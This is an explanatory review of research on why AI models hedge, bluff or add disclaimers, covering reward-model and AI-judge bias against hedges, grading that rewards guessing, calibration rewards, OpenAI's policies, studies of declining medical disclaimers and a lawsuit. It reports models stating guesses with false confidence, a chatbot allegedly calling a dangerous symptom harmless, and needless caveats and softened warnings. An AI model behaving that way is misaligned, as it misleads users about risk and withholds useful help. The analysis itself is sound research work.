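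These experiments show that models can copy a phrase without the information that justified it. They don't show that models copy self-protective wording, since the radiologists were comparing real scans and didn't need "unchanged" to protect themselves. Invented comparisons are also easier to detect than unwarranted hedges. "Unchanged" is plainly unfounded if the model never saw an earlier scan, but "cannot exclude pneumonia" is almost always true, so a model could copy it without justification and nobody would notice.

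### Inferring the author's aims

A model may learn about the people who hedge as well as the wording they use. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text well involves inferring what its author believes, wants and intends to communicate. A corpus is full of contradictions, but each document is usually fairly consistent, so guessing what kind of author wrote the beginning helps to predict the rest.

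Suppose half of all reports come from a radiologist who hedges 80% of statements and half from one who hedges 10%. A model that ignores authorship would give each statement a 45% chance of being hedged. But if the first statement in a report is hedged, the chance that the radiologist who hedges more wrote it rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The chance that the next statement is hedged is then about 72%. The model predicts better if its internal activity represents which radiologist is probably writing.

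Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents. Some authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and some believed both sets even where they conflicted. Andreas trained a small language model on the documents without labeling the authors. A simple classifier could still identify the type of author from the model's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial activity to the average for the first type of author, the model wrote that type's claims 89% of the time.

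Andreas also draws on research with real text. A model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and changing that unit changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote. In another experiment, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and described a desire to be truthful. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to less than 20%.

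By the same reasoning, a model could represent a report as the work of a defensive author, though it might need to represent only an author who hedges a lot. If one radiologist hedges from fear and another from habit, but they write identical reports, distinguishing them doesn't improve the model's predictions. Representing the motive helps only if the motive predicts something else in the text, such as extra hedges about diseases that often lead to lawsuits.

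Some texts also discuss the motive directly. Radiologists complain in published columns that colleagues hedge to protect themselves, and a model trained on those columns could learn to explain the practice. It might still fail to recognize a defensive hedge in an ordinary report, where nobody mentions the motive.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models take account of speakers' motives. They compared models' judgments with a mathematical account in which a speaker gives a weight λ to the listener's interests and 1 − λ to their own. Under the invented pneumonia costs, a radiologist hedges above a 10% risk if λ = 1, above 5.5% if λ = 0.5, and above 1% if λ = 0. The 5.5% threshold is the weighted cost of hedging, 0.55, divided by the cost of a miss, 10. A reader who knew λ could therefore tell how high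 the risk had to be for the radiologist to use the phrase.

The prompts for short scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine stated who was recommending something and what that person stood to gain. On these scenarios, the judgments of the four strongest models without extended reasoning correlated with the mathematical account at 0.79 to 0.91. On 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube, the correlations for the three models tested were all below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was 0.31.

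The results suggest that models can take a writer's motive into account when a prompt spells it out but often fail to do so in longer, more natural text. Radiology reports are harder still because the motive for hedging is less obvious than the sales motive in an advertisement. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. They had also been post-trained, so the experiments don't show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

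A model can represent an author's motive without having it. The model trained on the artificial encyclopedia could write as any of the three types of author, but Andreas points out that it held no consistent set of beliefs. Similarly, a model could predict what a frightened radiologist would write without trying to avoid anything itself. Pretraining gives it no reason to fear a wrong diagnosis. If the radiologist missed a pneumonia and wrote "clear lungs", the model gets a better score for predicting those words than for predicting the correct diagnosis.

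## How training rewards change expressions of doubt

A pretrained (base) model writes "cannot exclude pneumonia" about as often as similar texts in its training corpus do. In post-training, developers score the model's finished answers regardless of how closely the wording matches the corpus. If answers containing "cannot exclude" score lower than answers without it, training makes the phrase rarer.

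The scores can come from a model trained on human choices, from another AI system, or from an automatic check against a known solution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

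### Human raters and reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models from 2023 or earlier, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. They asked 284 multiple-choice questions using 49 prompts. With the basic prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Most of the other 48 prompts asked the models to show how sure they were. Across those prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty, with phrases such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained a hedge.

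Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time and hedged answers 68% of the time, so the hedges gave readers some information. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain, unhedged statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that began with something like "I'm certain". Training that removes a hedge therefore makes an answer sound more certain, even if it adds no claim of certainty.

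To find out where the confident tone came from, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained further on examples of good answers both used more hedges than expressions of certainty. A version trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models. These comparisons suggest that human feedback reduced hedging, but they cover only two old model families, and the versions may have differed in other ways.

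The researchers then tested an open-source reward model on answers to questions about capital cities, including answers with openings such as "I think it's". Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86. Under the formula commonly used to train reward models, a gap of *d* points means raters would choose the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*). If these scores follow that formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged answers implies raters would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time.

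The raters' choices used to train this reward model were much more even. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so an answer with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers. The raters were thus mildly biased against hedges rather than in favor of expressions of certainty. The reward model may have exaggerated this bias, but the test questions probably contributed to the gap, since raters have good reason to prefer a plain answer about a well-known capital city.

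Hedged answers may have lost votes because they were worse, not because they were hedged, since a writer who knows less may hedge more and also give a worse answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by scoring the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the top model on a standard ranking.

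A good reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The five reward models Fein and colleagues tested instead tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The bias Zhou and colleagues found therefore persisted in reward models available in 2026, although Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with them to see how much hedging would disappear.

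They reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They compared each model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before calculating the score. The corrected models generally scored the hedged versions higher when they had ranked the underlying answers wrongly, and the plain versions higher when they had ranked them correctly. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

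Raters may favor confident answers partly because they miss the mistakes in them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. If so, asking raters to tolerate hedges more would solve only part of the problem, since they would still overrate confident answers that contain mistakes.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, because human ratings are slow and expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and an answer that people had already marked as right or wrong. It also received a version of the marked answer with only a hedge added, such as "I'm not sure".

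The table gives the share of correct answers, all originally written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers after the researchers added hedges, but it showed a bias against hedged answers in another test, where judges had to choose the better of two answers. When only the correct answer carried a hedge, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3%, and GPT-4o's from 93.3% to 88.3%.

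Hedges barely affected human judges' accuracy, which was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones in a small test with 100 answers of each kind. This is consistent with the mild bias in the human preference data, because the judges checked answers against a reference, while the raters chose the answer they considered better overall. Someone can accept "I think it's Canberra" as correct and still prefer "Canberra".

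An AI judge's bias against hedging can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers alone, it won only 22.8% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to select training examples would discard many good answers because of their wording. Larger judges were generally less affected, so the newest ones may be fairer.

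### Grading that favors guessing

Automatic grading can discourage expressions of doubt even if nobody dislikes hedges. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff for the same reason students do in exams. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of someone's birthday would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

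"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Developers who want their models to score well on these benchmarks therefore have little reason to train them to admit ignorance. Many developers also use right-or-wrong scores directly as training rewards, especially for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

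Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for mistakes and state the penalty in the instructions. They choose a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The result is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise say "I don't know". For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which doesn't match their formula.)

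| Chance the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the model should decline to answer when its chance of error exceeds 10%, the same threshold as the patient's in the pneumonia example. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer, so the model should always guess. This puts it under even more pressure to sound sure than the radiologist whose colleagues mock indecision.

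Right-or-wrong grading can explain why a model guesses instead of saying "I don't know", but not why it drops words like "probably". A grader that looks only for the right city gives "probably Canberra" the same point as "Canberra". The loss of such words needs another explanation, such as the bias of raters and AI judges.

Kalai and colleagues published a later version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that confident falsehoods aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when unsure.

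### Rewarding accurate confidence

A penalty for mistakes trains a model to decide when to answer, but not how to describe its confidence. To train that too, developers can ask the model to state a probability with its answer and make the reward depend on both. The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to assess forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model states 90% confidence and is wrong, its score is 0.9², or 0.81.

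Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model earns one point for a correct answer and loses its Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

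The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% gives an expected reward of 0.49. Exaggerating doubt by stating 50% lowers it to 0.45, and exaggerating confidence by stating 100% lowers it to 0.40.

The formula also rewards correct answers. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is *p*², which rises with the chance of being correct. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

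The logarithmic score also rewards truthful probabilities, but it doesn't work in this combination because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 points for correctness and lose about 0.69. The model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Stangel and colleagues, uses a logarithmic score with a capped penalty. Damani and colleagues point out that this method rewards only calibration and can therefore reduce accuracy.

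Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another copy with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and tested all the models on similar questions and on six other datasets.

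| Model | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR made stated confidence much more accurate with almost no reduction in the number of correct answers. The improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, though the average gap was still large, at 21 points. Damani and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on mathematics, where the calibration error was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with RLCR.

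RLCR models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, and this analysis might have caused the improvement. To check, the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and asked the ordinary model to write one. The RLCR model's calibration error rose only to 0.09 and the ordinary model's fell only to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

Later research has found weaknesses in the formula. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, points out that correct and wrong answers earn the same reward when the model's confidence is 0%. This overlap may make training unstable, so the researchers tried giving the Brier score a third of its usual weight and designed another reward in which every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. The Brier score may not be essential. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*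 (2026) describes a more complex reward that also considers how well a model's confidence works across different questions. Removing the Brier score from that reward made little difference and sometimes helped.

Another weakness is that habits from earlier training can limit what a well-designed reward can teach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that in this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries. The procedure typically generates several answers to a question, compares their rewards and makes the better ones more likely. If the model states 95% confidence in every answer, comparing their rewards can't reveal that 40% would have earned more.

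A model can be well calibrated without having learned when a small risk is worth mentioning. Training it on the Brier score can't teach it this, because the score doesn't measure the harm an error would do.

### Training the wording

People usually don't ask for a percentage with an answer, so developers may want a model to use words like "probably" when appropriate. To apply a reward like RLCR's to such words, developers would first need to convert each hedge into a number.

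In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident 10,000 model-written sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used some of these ratings to train a small program to score new sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with almost 14 for GPT-5. The test covered only about 1,600 sentences on which at least three people had roughly agreed, so the error is probably larger for more ambiguous hedges. When they trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on their data, its hedges became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

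Eikema and colleagues introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in 2025 to make a model's wording match its internal confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) includes it among methods that first estimate this confidence, for example from the agreement of repeated answers. Developers then add a suitable phrase to each answer and train the model on the results. If a model answered "Canberra" in seven of ten attempts, a training example might read "It's probably Canberra". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reports that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning improved the calibration of hedges.

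Training a model to express its internal confidence doesn't guarantee that the confidence is justified. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten attempts, this training would teach it to state the mistake without hedging. RLCR avoids the problem by comparing answers with the truth, but it needs questions with known answers.

A model may express a probability poorly in words even when it has the correct number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer, and asked them to choose from phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The choices were poorly calibrated, even when the prompt supplied the statistics the models needed. Most of the models were small, but the result suggests that training a model to state accurate percentages may not be enough to correct its hedges.

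### Calibration before and after post-training

The effect of post-training on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the pretrained model assigned well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options, but the probabilities matched the model's accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning. Ulmer and colleagues cite research that found the same decline in other models trained with human feedback, although the percentages those models stated in words became better calibrated.

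These results are compatible because pretraining doesn't directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the base model's stated confidence was already far too high, with a calibration error of 0.53, so there was no accurate calibration for post-training to destroy.

The right-or-wrong reward reduced the calibration error to 0.37 because the model answered more questions correctly, even though it had practically stopped expressing doubt. A model that was right 63% of the time and claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have exactly the same error. That constant confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones, and Damani and colleagues found that the trained model's confidence did no better than chance at this. On other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the calibration error rose.

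Training may affect verbal hedges differently from percentages. The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more hedges than expressions of certainty, so there were hedges for human feedback to remove. The examples developers use in post-training can also make a model sound more certain. Ulmer and colleagues examined four collections of such examples and found more expressions of certainty than hedges in three, although many phrases were ambiguous.

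More recent training may bring back some expressions of doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which models trained to reason at length expressed uncertainty more often as they backtracked and considered alternatives. Users may not see more hedges, because a model can write "wait, that may be wrong" in its reasoning and still give an unhedged final answer. Still, this finding is a reason not to assume that a pattern in GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 holds for the reasoning models of 2026.

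### What can survive from the corpus

If rewards remove most of the hedges a model learned in pretraining, the rest may depend more on later training than on the corpus. But a large fall in hedging doesn't show that the corpus has stopped mattering.

Suppose a base model hedges in half of its answers about X-rays and a tenth of its answers about recipes. Post-training then divides the odds of a hedge by nine for both subjects, so the model hedges in 10% of its answers about X-rays and about 1.2% of its answers about recipes. Post-training has determined how much the model hedges overall, but the contrast between the two subjects still comes from pretraining. If radiologists' fear of lawsuits had helped to create that contrast, it would still affect which subjects the model hedges on more, even though the model seldom hedges.

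Some evidence suggests that the training corpus still influences a model's choice of words. Ulmer and colleagues compared how often phrases of certainty and doubt appeared in several collections of human text and in the answers of six commercial models. The frequency rankings were moderately similar, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. They couldn't tell whether the models had trained on those collections, and common words such as "may" would probably rank high in any English text. The correlations are therefore much better evidence that models inherit general vocabulary than that they inherit a defensive habit.

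Models can also keep an ability they rarely use. Tao and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to hedge when it was unsure reduced the calibration error of its wording from 0.48 to 0.34 on difficult factual questions. The instruction didn't retrain the model, so the model must already have had some ability to hedge appropriately. That ability could have come from either stage of training.

Rewards depend on wording, so training doesn't automatically keep honest hedges and remove self-protective ones. If a reward model subtracts the same amount for every "cannot exclude", the trained model is most likely to keep the phrase where the base model was most likely to write it. That might be where the evidence is truly uncertain, or where radiologists used the phrase by habit. In the second case, training could remove many useful hedges and leave the formulaic ones.

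Heavy penalties for confident mistakes could also create self-protective hedging that wasn't in the corpus. On general questions, raters mildly disfavored hedges and reward models strongly penalized them, which suggests that training reduces hedging instead. But those results are averages over trivia, summaries and everyday requests, so they are weak evidence about medical or legal answers, where raters may value caution. Company policies may also require disclaimers on such subjects, whatever raters prefer.

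To help separate these influences, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same medical, legal and everyday questions and measure how much the odds of a hedge changed in each group. If the odds fell by a similar factor in every group, the extra hedging in medical answers would probably come from pretraining. If they fell for everyday questions but rose for medical ones, post-training would be the better explanation. Zhou and colleagues used questions from 57 subjects but reported only an overall comparison of base and tuned models, which can't distinguish the two cases.

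## Disclaimers and referrals chosen by AI developers

When a chatbot writes "I am an AI, not a doctor", the sentence probably comes from a developer who wanted it there, or from the output of an earlier model whose developer did, rather than from doctors' writing. Developers are therefore the main alternative to the training corpus as a source of self-protective wording. A company that fears lawsuits can add caution to its product even if the model never learned to hedge from doctors' and lawyers' writing.

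A developer can write example answers that end with a referral and train the model to imitate them, or instruct raters to mark down medical answers that lack one. It can also ask for referrals in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that the user usually doesn't see. Example answers and ratings change the model itself, while a system prompt works only when it is included. A warning in the terms of use or under the chat box protects the company without affecting the model.

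### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version opens with three goals: making models useful, preventing serious harm, and keeping the company's "license to operate" by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm". Listing legal protection as a goal doesn't show which rules serve it. OpenAI trains its models toward the document but says they don't yet fully follow it.

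Under the most relevant rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", the model should inform users on medical, legal and financial questions without giving definitive advice that a licensed professional ought to give. It should also include a short disclaimer, a referral when appropriate, or both.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. In the approved answer, the model explains that dizziness has many possible causes, that this kind is typically a drop in blood pressure, and that standing up slowly may help. It recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, but doesn't mention that it isn't a doctor itself. The rejected answer is a bare diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." OpenAI's example therefore calls for a hedge inside the answer as well as a referral. The hedge is honest,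 because one sentence about symptoms isn't enough for a diagnosis.

Several other examples discourage empty caution. OpenAI rejects "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as a reply to someone considering suicide, even when a hotline follows. If a user asks for help with a kitchen knife, the model may say it is not an expert, but it should point out the loose grip. Only recommending professional guidance counts as refusing to help.

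The example about a gas leak is harder to defend. The approved answer to a user whose kitchen smells strongly of gas is that they "might consider leaving the area immediately", followed by advice to contact the emergency services because the model is not a trained professional. The user should almost certainly leave, and a softer instruction could delay them. OpenAI's stated reason is that the model shouldn't be prescriptive, which is closer to politeness than to fear of blame. The hedge reflects neither the evidence nor the danger, and developers can introduce hedges like it even if no doctor or lawyer has written them before.

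The rule on regulated advice predates the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it in an account of the February 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule, although the August update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the rule, so the same model may add a referral in one app and omit it in another.

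Users can counter lawyers' pressure on AI developers to add caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and credited user feedback. Adding an extra "cannot exclude" had almost no downside for the invented radiologist. The downside is greater for a company whose customers find caveats annoying, so the risk has to be higher before a caveat is worth including.

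#### Rules for customers

OpenAI's usage policies bar customers from using its products to give people individual legal or medical advice, or any other advice that requires a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. After OpenAI updated the policies on October 29, 2025, rumors spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give such advice. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, OpenAI called this false. Karan Singhal, its head of medical AI, said that ChatGPT had never been a replacement for experts but could still help people understand medical and legal subjects. The restriction predates the update, since it appears in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on October 3.

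In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson also expected ChatGPT to keep answering these questions, and read the revisions as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as using disclaimers about legal advice to shift liability away from themselves. Terms like these can protect a company without changing its model's answers, so they are weak evidence about where the model's wording comes from.

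Anthropic has argued that a rule to always recommend professional help could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the user.

### How disclaimers fell between 2022 and 2025

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models told users that they were not medical professionals. The test set included 500 health questions that people commonly search for online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. It also included 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model received every question and image three times.

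The disclaimer count included statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", found by text search and manual review. It excluded referrals such as "I suggest you consult your physician", because these don't describe the model's own limits.

Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text answers from the model released in 2022, 12.4% from models released in 2023, 7.5% from those released in 2024 and 0.97% from those released in 2025. The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025. A straight line fitted to the four averages falls by 8.1 percentage points a year.

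The decline in disclaimers since 2022 is less certain than it looks. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022, and the later figures are averages across models, which a single outlier can dominate. Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers, which accounts for about 6.4 percentage points of the 7.5% average for the nine models of 2024. Comparing models from the same developer gives better evidence of a decline.

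| Developer | Earlier model | Disclaimers in text answers | 2025 model | Disclaimers in text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16.5% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the rates they give for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added them to 3.1% of its answers about skin and to no others. But Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about X-rays and 26.0% about skin. Weighting the four models and three kinds of image equally gives an average of about 10%, so the rate roughly halved.

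#### Danger and accuracy

Models added disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms and X-rays showing pneumonia, than to low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo added them for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those in the most suspicious category. That category made up a fifth of the mammograms, so it accounted for about 31% of the answers with a disclaimer (0.52 × 0.2 / 0.34). The disclaimer therefore carried a little information about danger, but a patient reading "I am not a doctor" could not know that.

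The pattern was different for text, where disclaimers appeared across all models in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and 12.6% about mental health, but only 4.8% about emergencies and 2.5% about drug safety. A wrong answer about a drug interaction can kill someone and seems at least as likely to lead to a lawsuit as a wrong answer about symptoms, so neither the danger to users nor the company's legal risk explains these rates well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive subjects.

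Models that diagnosed images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The relationship was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70, and not statistically significant for X-rays or skin conditions taken separately. Newer models may be both more accurate and less inclined to disclaim, and the researchers did not measure how sure the models were of each answer, so the correlation does not show that models drop disclaimers because they are surer of their answers.

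### Models of 2026

A larger and more recent study covers only mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 case descriptions, including depression, insomnia and ordinary grief. Each had three versions, told by a clinician about a patient, by a caregiver about a loved one, or by the person themselves. They paired each version with each of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medication. They sent every combination three times to 41 models from eight developers, with no system prompt, and collected 35,055 answers.

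A language model classified 85% of the answers as recommending a professional and 11% as containing a disclaimer. The figure for disclaimers is more reliable. On a sample of 200 answers, human coders agreed 93% of the time about disclaimers but only 77% about referrals. They found referrals in 74% of the sample, while the model found them in 85%.

The table shows answers to people who described their own problems.

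| Model | Answers with a referral | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

A model that gives more referrals doesn't necessarily give more disclaimers. GPT-5.6 Sol referred all of these users to a professional and never gave a disclaimer, which OpenAI's rule permits. A study that counts only disclaimers, as the one by Sharma and colleagues did, would score such a model zero for caution.

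Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern in disclaimer use across developers or model generations. Twenty-one models used disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, but Grok 4.6 used them often. Sharma and colleagues had found none in Grok 3, but the two studies used different questions, so the difference doesn't prove that xAI brought disclaimers back.

Both teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their results show how much the questions matter. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 4% to 24%, depending on who was asking. Different model versions or counting rules may explain part of the gap. Even so, the decline would have started from a very different level with another set of questions, and the 11% for 2026 can't simply be added to the end of the earlier series.

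The speaker's role also mattered. Models referred 95% of caregivers and patients to a professional but only 66% of clinicians, and they used disclaimers in 14% of answers to caregivers and patients and 6% of answers to clinicians. It makes sense to refer clinicians less often, and the difference could reflect honest concern for the reader, a developer's rule about the public, or imitation of human experts, who write differently for colleagues.

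### What the changes reveal about the source

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o added disclaimers to 11.7% of its mammogram answers, the August version to 1.7%, and the November version to 0%. Human medical writing didn't change that much in six months. Revised post-training is a far more plausible cause of the drop than a new training corpus, because these are successive versions of one model.

The distribution of disclaimers across subjects also suggests that developers chose them. In the Sharma study, GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about drug safety. If it had picked up the habit from disclaimers on medical websites, it should have learned it from pages about drugs too. Deliberate training on mental-health questions would explain the gap more easily.

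Developers can change this wording, but they may not have intended every change. If raters find disclaimers tedious, their ratings could train a model to drop them even if no one at the company decided to remove them. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the decline, because companies don't disclose enough about how they train their models. OpenAI's March 2026 update is a documented case of deliberate trimming, but it came a year after Sharma and colleagues ran their tests.

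Omitting the system prompt doesn't fully separate the effects of training from those of instructions either, because OpenAI may insert its own messages ahead of the text that outside developers send, possibly without their knowledge. Both studies also left out warnings displayed outside the answer. ChatGPT displays a general reminder to check important facts, which OpenAI describes as independent of the model's responses. A company might reasonably prefer one reminder on the screen to a disclaimer in every reply, and the rate of disclaimers in replies could then fall to zero without the company becoming less cautious about liability.

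Neither study counted the hedges inside answers, so this evidence doesn't show where those hedges come from. Hedges and disclaimers could vary independently. For example, a model could drop all its disclaimers and still hedge as often as its training text does. The dizziness example shows that developers also try to influence hedges, but not how much they succeed.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

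Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in 2026 after nearly dying of blood clots in both lungs. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT had advised Winters to stay in a recliner and avoid moving much, and doctors later said the immobility had probably caused the clots. Hours before the emergency, Winters told ChatGPT about tenderness in the groin. It allegedly replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of existing problems and "not something dangerous".

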